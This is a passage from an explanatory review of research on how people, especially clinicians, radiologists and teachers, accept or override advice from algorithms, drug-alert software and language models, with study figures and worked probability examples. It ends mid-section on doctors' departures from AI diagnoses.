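In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people alter the model's forecasts. Participants forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% used the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

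The amount of control hardly mattered. In another experiment with the same task, 47% of participants used the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could move it by up to 2. Those allowed up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only about 5 on average.

The type of control did affect accuracy. In a version of the airline task, some participants could change the model's forecast by any amount in 10 of 20 cases, while others could make only small changes to each forecast. About three-quarters of the people offered each option chose it. But the participants with 10 unlimited changes forecast no better overall than people who had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or not use the model, partly because they made large changes where they could. An expert's veto over AI suggestions looks a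 lot like those unlimited changes, except that the expert may have a good reason for using it.

### Weight on advice

Making people choose between two forecasters is a crude test, because in practice people often move part of the way towards advice. Psychologists measure how far they move with a quantity called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

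Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, then receives the advice "163" and settles on 149. They have moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so they gave it a weight of 30%. People typically give another person's advice a weight of 30–35%. If that person is a randomly chosen peer, the best policy is usually to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 50%.

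Whether 30% is too low depends on what information the expert and the algorithm each have. Suppose again that an outcome is X plus U, that only the expert can observe U, and that the algorithm's advice is X. An expert who knows both X and U exactly should give the advice no weight, because it contains nothing new. But if the expert knows nothing about U and reads X with some error, the right weight is 100%. Moving 30% of the way is therefore too much for the first expert and too little for the second. A low weight is evidence of bias only if the researcher can rule out private information or show that the expert used it badly.

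In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 lay people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, and the man weighed 164. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Participants also relied more on algorithms when forecasting songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). When 119 researchers predicted the attraction result, on average they expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

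But participants who preferred algorithms to other people could still give their advice too little weight. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's estimates. A participant's own guess should have counted for only about 1/315 of the final estimate, yet participants moved only 34% of the way from their guess to the algorithm's. People also favoured their own judgement. When asked whose forecast should determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

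Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups estimated the man's weight and the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and that Britain would formally start to leave the EU by July 2017. The professionals relied little on advice, whatever its source. They were about as accurate as the lay people when the advice was labelled as human, and less accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic.

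The professionals may well have had private information about sanctions or Brexit, but if they had used it well, they should have been more accurate than the lay people. The accuracy comparison is weak evidence, however, because it rests on only three events. For one of them the advice was badly wrong: it gave a 12% chance of sanctions, which came days before the deadline. An older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, similarly found that people with more expertise in the subject relied less on an algorithm and performed worse.

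### Overriding an AI that is 95% sure

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran one of the few experiments in which participants could obtain private information. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 lay people, recruited online, to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw, beside each statement, a probability that it was true, produced by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements marked "70%" were true. Participants could search the web, which GPT-4o could not do, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

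Participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had always followed the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so what they found or already knew was useful. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy its answer. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, said in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it was 95% sure that a statement was true.

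Overriding a 95% figure isn't always a mistake, because one statement in 20 at that level is false and a web search might reveal which. To see how it can go wrong, it helps to work in odds. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the statement is true. Suppose a participant's search turns up something that is three times as likely to appear if the statement is false. The odds fall to 19/3, or about 6 to 1, so the statement is still 86% likely to be true. The participant might call it false anyway for either of two reasons:

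- Overconfidence: they treat their own finding as much stronger than it is, say 27 times as likely if the statement is false. The odds become 19/27, which is a probability of 41%.
- AI neglect: they judge their own finding correctly but treat the AI's 95% as if it were only 73%, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. Dividing by 3 gives a probability of 47%.

To separate overconfidence in one's own evidence from undervaluing the AI's, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people judged some statements without the AI's figure and others with it. The judgements made without it showed how informative people's own evidence was. The researchers could then estimate how strongly people responded to their own evidence and to the AI's when they had both. Nearly all the under-response to the AI came from overconfidence, and people gave the AI's figure about as much weight as it deserved.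 This split depends on a model of how people combine evidence, so it is less certain than the accuracy figures. There was also simpler evidence of overconfidence in the first experiment, where 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true.

Findings about lay people may not apply to professionals. When some of the same researchers ran an experiment with radiologists, the under-response came almost entirely from neglecting the AI. Moehring suggests that radiologists learn through long practice how reliable their own readings are.

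The second experiment also tested different ways of dividing the work. People who saw the AI's figure and decided every case were right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest after seeing its figure. Accuracy was almost the same, 74.7%, when people decided the rest without seeing the figure. People's private information therefore helped, but mainly where the AI's confidence was low.

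GPT-4o is now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### Letting the machine's errors stand

People can also reject algorithmic advice less than they should. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led one to reject it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested for this bias among 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some believed a colleague had given the mark, and others believed an AI system had.

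The proposed mark was always wrong. In the harsh version the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, and in the lenient version the student had one and deserved 2. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, so the AI could not plausibly have had information they lacked.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.59 points away from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from an AI, compared with 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague. The difference was somewhat larger in the researchers' regression, at 0.30 points, and their headline figure of 22% is based on that estimate. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its stated source made no reliable difference.

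Teachers who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been off by 3 points. The average remaining error was 46% of that with the human label and 53% with the AI label, so much of the problem was that teachers stuck too closely to any proposed mark. The stakes were also low, because the student was fictional and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

The teachers rated the AI grader well below a human colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, yet they corrected its harsh marks less. Asking experts whether they trust AI may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will reject its suggestions. The low ratings also make the researchers' explanation harder to accept, since they attribute over half the effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as able and responsible. According to *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's summary of the study, younger teachers, those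 with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

A more accurate AI can also make people less careful. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. In the fact-checking experiment too, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain. But the reduced effort did little harm in that experiment, and Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the AI's figure still improved their accuracy overall.

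### When each error is more likely

The same person can accept incorrect AI suggestions and reject correct ones, and their overall rate of following the AI does not show how often they make each error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the two errors separately in a study of experienced tutors and novices judging whether praise for students was appropriate.

People seem most likely to reject good advice when they have seen the algorithm fail and are comparing it with their own judgement. The failure can even be on a different task from the one the advice concerns. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops needed. They received a helpful rule for the easy crop but had to work out the hard one themselves. The AI made the best possible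 predictions for the easy crop, but when it made systematic errors on the hard one, people also became less willing to let it handle the easy one.

Errors could also have the opposite effect. If the AI was excellent on the hard crop but made errors on the easy one, people relied on it more for the hard crop. A scientist who uses one AI system for several jobs might make a similar mistake, such as distrusting its predictions about molecules because it got a reference wrong.

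Whether people accept algorithmic advice also depends on the subject, but not in a simple way. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite studies in which people avoided algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seemed subjective. Yet the participants who forecast romantic attraction, a highly subjective task, preferred algorithmic advice. In medicine, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data behind a claim that patients always prefer a human. They found that patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

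People are more likely to over-rely on AI when it is usually right and checking its work takes effort. The example of the Greek teachers shows that people can also over-rely on it when checking is easy, at least if the AI errs by being too strict.

A chemist who tests a generative model's suggestions sees the model make mistakes all the time. In laboratory experiments, seeing a model make mistakes was enough to turn people away from it, even when it performed better than they did. But the chemist can also learn from those mistakes which kinds of molecule the model gets wrong, and rejecting more suggestions of those kinds would be a reasonable use of experience.

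## What do clinicians' overrides of software alerts show?

Doctors in many hospitals order medicines on a computer. The software checks each order against rules about doses, allergies, kidney function and the patient's other drugs, and shows an alert if the order breaks a rule. These alerts are a simple kind of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Most such software doesn't use machine learning.

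*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes how the alerts worked in clinics affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. For the most dangerous drug combinations, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For combinations likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a short list: will monitor, will adjust the dose, patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternative, or "other". Milder warnings didn't interrupt the doctor.

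Alert software logs every response, so it probably holds the largest record of experts rejecting a machine's advice. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers about 1.6 million drug alerts and care reminders shown to 112 clinicians over three and a half years. Outcomes are also easier to find than for molecules a chemist rejects, because a doctor who overrides a drug alert usually gives the drug, and researchers can then look up what happened to the patient.

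### How often reviewers side with the doctor

Slight, Nanji and colleagues counted 157,483 alerts in the same Harvard clinics between 2009 and 2011 (*Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics*). Doctors overrode 53% of them. Reviewers checked 600 of the overrides against patients' charts and judged 53% of those 600 appropriate. In a three-year study of a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate.

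Those averages hide large differences between types of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, including these two and a later one from six intensive care units in Boston. The table shows how often clinic doctors overrode each type of alert and what share of overrides reviewers judged appropriate in each setting.

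| Alert type | Overridden, clinics | Appropriate, clinics | Appropriate, hospital | Appropriate, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 98% | – |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 2% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | 85% | 57% | 83% | – |

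Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly fine everywhere. For kidney alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 2% to 88%, and much of the difference probably comes from the software. Before the intensive care study, the hospital had replaced its own system with a commercial one. Half of the kidney overrides in that study concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no active alerts, and most of these new alerts were clinically unimportant. (The 14% for age alerts in intensive care rests on only 21 overrides.)

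### Harm after an override

Only five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. In the intensive care study, researchers reviewed 2,448 overrides and then checked the charts of patients who had received the drug. The reviewers assessing harm did not know which overrides their colleagues had judged appropriate. They found 16.5 definite or possible drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

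The reviewers' opinions had some connection with patients' outcomes, but the sixfold difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. Of the 56 injuries, 52 were only possibly due to the drug. Many were abnormal readings of the QT interval, a measurement on a heart trace that some drugs lengthen, rather than illnesses. Reviewers considered the patient's starting QT interval when judging whether an override was appropriate, so they were probably more likely to call an override inappropriate if the patient started near the danger level. Such a patient was probably also more likely to cross that level whatever the doctor did.

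### When a high override rate is right

Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. The software catches 9 of the 10 but flags 10% of the 990 safe orders, which adds 99 false alarms. Of the 108 alerts, 9 are true, a precision of about 8%. A doctor with perfect judgement would override the other 99, so their override rate would be 92%.

Obeying every alert would mean withholding 99 safe drugs to stop 9 dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous order is more than 11 times as bad as withholding a safe one. This may well be true if the danger is cardiac arrest, but not if it is mild nausea.

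Reading the alerts before deciding is much less burdensome than obeying them all. At 20 seconds each, 108 alerts take 36 minutes to read, or 4 minutes for every dangerous order caught. That time is well spent if the danger is serious, though 99 of the alerts interrupt the doctor needlessly.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, found similar proportions in a Seoul emergency department. They reviewed 382 alerts, all for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and judged 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, close to the 92.7% judged irrelevant, but the alerts they overrode included 15 of the 28 relevant ones.

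The overrides still carried some information about relevance, because doctors overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts but 54% of the relevant ones. About 4% of the alerts they overrode were relevant, compared with about 48% of those they followed. The override rate alone doesn't show this difference, because it would have been about the same if doctors had chosen which alerts to override at random.

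### Knowledge that was already in the chart

A doctor may override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, which the rule behind the alert doesn't take into account. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. In 70% of cases, the hospital had given the patient the same drug before, usually after the allergy was recorded. Only 10% of alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs.

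Prescribers overrode 98.9% of these alerts. The rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record of it, and 98.5% when the alert listed a potentially life-threatening reaction. What prescribers knew about the patient therefore made almost no difference to whether they overrode an alert. The overrides could still have been right, because some patients without a record may have taken the drug at home or elsewhere, and many of those alerts were probably false too. But these prescribers overrode so many alerts that an override is almost no evidence about the patient.

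Masud and colleagues estimate that the software could safely suppress 52–70% of the alerts by checking whether the patient had tolerated the drug before, information that was already on the hospital's computers.

### Worn-down attention

Alert fatigue usually means ignoring true alarms because of repeated false ones. Ancker and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. If clinicians get used to an alert, they should accept it less often as the months pass. If they are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they receive more of them, especially repeats for the same patient.

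The evidence supported overload as an explanation for why clinicians did not accept reminders. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician accepted any given reminder, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, and acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw.

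Clinicians may ignore repeated reminders because they are tired of alerts or because the alerts are poor. A reminder that a clinician has already dismissed for the same patient is less likely to be useful the second time, so ignoring it can be reasonable. A better test of fatigue would be whether clinicians miss more of the relevant alerts when irrelevant ones surround them. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which inappropriate overrides were more common when more unimportant alerts appeared at the same time.

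Sometimes an alert comes at a bad time. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a chart with a specific goal, at a time when updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority.

### The quickest reason to click

The reasons that clinicians select when they override an alert are poor evidence of what they were thinking. Slight and colleagues took 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts from the 62 clinicians who overrode them most often, and judged 338 appropriate. In 121 of those, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed this monitoring in only 43. The reason "Patient has already tolerated combination" was more reliable, because in 63 of 78 cases the patient had been on the newer drug long enough to support it.

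Doctors can also have a good reason and not record it. In 80 cases they clicked "other" and typed nothing, yet the notes contained a possible reason for 70. Most often, the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

Judging an override "appropriate" is also problematic, because the judgment is another expert's opinion. Poly and colleagues report agreement between reviewers for 11 of their 23 studies, and it was high in all 11, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the reviewers were applying the same written criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right. Reviewers in Seoul agreed less, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor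 had responded well.

The share of overrides judged appropriate can vary widely with the reviewers' criteria. Slight and colleagues judged 68% of their interaction overrides appropriate, or 43% counting only cases where the doctor carried out the intended action. The table above gives 12% for the same type of alert in the same group of clinics and the same years. Unless Poly and colleagues miscopied that figure, the two sets of reviewers must have used quite different criteria.

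### Fewer and better alerts

Machine learning can make alerts more precise by comparing an order with what doctors usually prescribe for similar patients. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), a system called MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. The alerts were five times as relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes, presumably per alert.

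The override rate can fall without any change in doctors' behaviour. In the example with 108 alerts, removing 90 of the false alarms leaves 9 true alerts and 9 false ones. The perfect doctor's override rate falls from 92% to 50%, although they decide every remaining case as before. To learn whether better precision has restored doctors' attention, researchers would need to compare the share of relevant alerts doctors follow before and after the change.

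Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studied another system, MedGuard, at a Taiwanese hospital in 2023. It flags drugs that don't match any diagnosis in the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis that would. It flagged only 2.3% of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted a suggestion for 57% of those. But accepting often meant adding a missing diagnosis, which is much easier than giving up a drug the doctor wanted to prescribe. Acceptance also fell from 72% to 51% during the year, though the hospital was adding departments then, so new users may explain some of the fall. The study had no comparison group, and its authors include staff of the company that makes MedGuard.

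### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. A widely used warning system from Epic, a maker of medical records software, scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the system's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the first version.

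Precision had roughly doubled, but clinicians see individual warnings, and one patient can trigger many. Only 2–4% of the high scores came within four hours before sepsis began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 31,951 hospital stays. Precision was 14.5% per patient but 4% per prediction, or 24 false alarms for each true one. Hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the scores, not whether clinicians ignored fewer of them.

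Some evidence suggests that responding to sepsis alerts helps. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) summarises a study of a different system, TREWS, that covered over 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and the patients whose alerts they left unaddressed may have differed in other ways, such as being harder to diagnose.

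A randomised trial in Thailand avoids that problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the group with machine-learned alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care.

### Alerts from a language model

Language models can read a doctor's notes as well as the coded parts of the record, so they should produce fewer irrelevant alerts. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested such a model at 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

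The clinical officers fully followed 20% of these alerts, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%. They overrode a far smaller share than clinicians did in the studies of rule-based alerts, though the comparison is loose because the staff and country were different. The panel still thought that 716 of the 1,000 responses were unjustified. Officers had rejected the advice in only 232 cases, so they had followed it at least partly in at least 484 of the responses the panel criticised.

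The effect on patients' outcomes was less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Ignoring good advice may have done patients little harm, or the trial may have been too small to detect the harm.

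In an earlier evaluation in the same network, the problem was that clinicians accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) covers 1,469 patient records from 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, even though the model's guidance nearly always agreed with local guidelines. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes.

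## When doctors and AI disagree on a diagnosis, who is right?

A diagnostic AI system answers the same question as the doctor, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, whereas a drug alert only checks the doctor's order against a rule. Researchers can therefore score the doctor and the diagnostic system against the same standard and see which did better when they disagreed. The result depends a lot on what information each had. A radiologist may have the patient's history while the AI has only the image. In most trials of language models, both get the same written case, so the doctor knows nothing about the patient that the AI doesn't.

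### X-rays with and without the history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which estimates the probability of each of several conditions from the X-ray alone.

The radiologists worked with four sets of information:

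- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results
- the X-ray and the AI's probabilities
- all three

They set a slider to the probability that the patient had each condition, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The patient's history can matter a lot. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, but without a cough the patch is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more serious possibility.

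Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient's case only once. Another 33 read the same 60 cases four times, once with each of the four sets of information, and waited at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings let the researchers compare how the same radiologist read the same case with different information.

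Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the "correct" answer was the average judgement of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. The experiment therefore measures agreement with other experts, not what later happened to the patients.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reported in the August 2026 revision of their paper. In the original version, for which they recruited 180 radiologists, it beat almost two-thirds of them. They measured accuracy as the chance of giving a higher probability to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, and the best possible combination of its probabilities with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88.

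Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. So radiologists hold useful private information, though the effect is small. The effect may also be somewhat inflated, because the specialists had read the same history, which would bring the two groups closer even where it misled them both.

Seeing the AI's probabilities didn't improve radiologists' readings on average. The radiologists did take them into account, since the gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Their readings improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. Seeing the AI's probabilities also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed the readings of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

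### Counting the same shadow twice

Someone who combines evidence correctly can't do worse on average by getting more of it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists revised their opinions:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI's output if the patient has the condition, divided by its probability if the patient doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the weight on the AI's output (b) and the weight on the radiologist's own reading (d) both equal 1, and the ratio must account for what the radiologist already knows. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's output about a quarter of the weight it should have had. The formula also fitted best if radiologists were assumed to treat the AI's opinion as independent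 of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how this second mistake can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. If nothing else is known about the patient, this is evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9) ≈ 3.9. But the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow and put the probability at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. The AI's estimate also reflects that shadow. If the AI usually gives patients with such shadows a much higher probability, 30% is reassuring, and the right likelihood ratio might be 0.5. The odds should then fall to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

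A radiologist who ignores the overlap instead multiplies 1.5 by 3.9 and gets 85%. The estimated weights give 3.9^0.26 × 1.5^0.88 ≈ 2.0, or 67%. Giving the AI too little weight makes the error smaller in this case, but the radiologist still raises their estimate when they should lower it.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why radiologists sometimes made worse decisions with it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who make only this mistake adjust their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so they never make a worse decision than they would have without the AI. Treating overlapping evidence as independent, however, can make decisions worse.

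The researchers checked this by sorting readings by the predicted effect of ignoring the overlap. In 22.5% of readings, ignoring it would push the radiologist the wrong way, and the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where radiologists should still have benefited from the AI, the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where the theory made no clear prediction, the error rose by 0.032. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average effect was close to zero.

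Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This counts against another explanation, that they fear being sued for missing something and so let the AI raise their probabilities but never lower them.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own badly, it may be better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case based on the AI's estimate of the probability that the lung had a cloudy area. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 a patient and the AI's cost nothing, and estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding.

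If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in the 51% of cases where the AI's prediction is most uncertain, and in most of those they should not see the AI's probability. This would reduce both errors and cost compared with having radiologists read every case. The researchers conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work separately.

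That advice depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. If they combined evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. The participants had seen only 50 example patients with the AI's output beforehand, and longer practice with feedback might have taught them more. CheXpert is also an old system that uses only images. A newer one with access to the patient's history would have some of the information that only the radiologists had here, and its assessments would overlap with theirs even more.

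### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Patients' outcomes are a stronger test than specialists' opinions. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model on hospital records to predict which patients' tests would find a blocked artery that needed treatment, then looked at patients where the doctor's decision differed from the model's prediction.

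The doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those tests seldom led to useful treatment. They also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of those patients went on to have heart attacks or die. Fear of lawsuits or payment per test could explain why doctors ordered unnecessary tests, but not why they left high-risk patients untested.

Too many of the high-risk patients whom the doctors left untested did badly afterwards. The doctors may have had private information, such as how ill a patient looked, but if that had justified not testing them, these patients should have done well.

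It's harder to rule out that doctors skipped a test because they knew the patient was too frail for the treatment a positive result would lead to. Such a patient might die soon after the visit, and testing wouldn't have helped. Mullainathan and Obermeyer addressed this by comparing shifts. Some emergency teams test more than others, and patients don't choose which shift they arrive on. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing were less likely to die, so at least some of the untested patients would have benefited from a test. Private information may well explain many decisions not to test, but not all of them.

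The researchers also found that doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. A model that weighs many weak signs together has an advantage over a doctor who makes these mistakes.

### Doctors working with language models

Language models can suggest a diagnosis from a written description of the patient, and several trials have compared doctors alone, doctors with a model and the model alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) followed up an earlier trial in which physicians with GPT-4 did no better than those without it, and worse than GPT-4 alone. They suspected that the physicians hadn't known how to use the model. For the new trial, they instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the physician, then compare the two analyses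 and criticise both. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France, on complex kidney cases. About half saw a suggestion from GPT-5 after giving their first answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The study's AI system, CORA, looks up guidelines and textbooks and shows its sources. It used Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers.

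| Trial | What the score measures | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Marks for reasoning, diagnosis and next steps | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among three named | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct multiple-choice answer | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

Of the two figures for doctors with GPT-4, 82% is for those who gave their own answer first and 85% is for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference between these groups could be due to chance, as could the difference between doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone. The 87.5% for CORA is calculated from counts in the paper.

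In all three trials, doctors did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. None of the three models is still a leading one.

Other trials are less consistent on whether AI helps. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis in their top three in 62% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it, after statistical adjustment. But MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a language model certified in the European Union saved doctors time without making their diagnoses of rheumatic disease more accurate.

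The form of the advice can matter too. In the radiology study *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a model's advice were more accurate when results for all the formats were combined, but neither the model's standard answer nor a list of five possible diagnoses measurably improved accuracy on its own.

### When doctors keep their own answer

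Whether a doctor's departures from the AI help or harm comes down to simple arithmetic:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + correct departures − wrong departures

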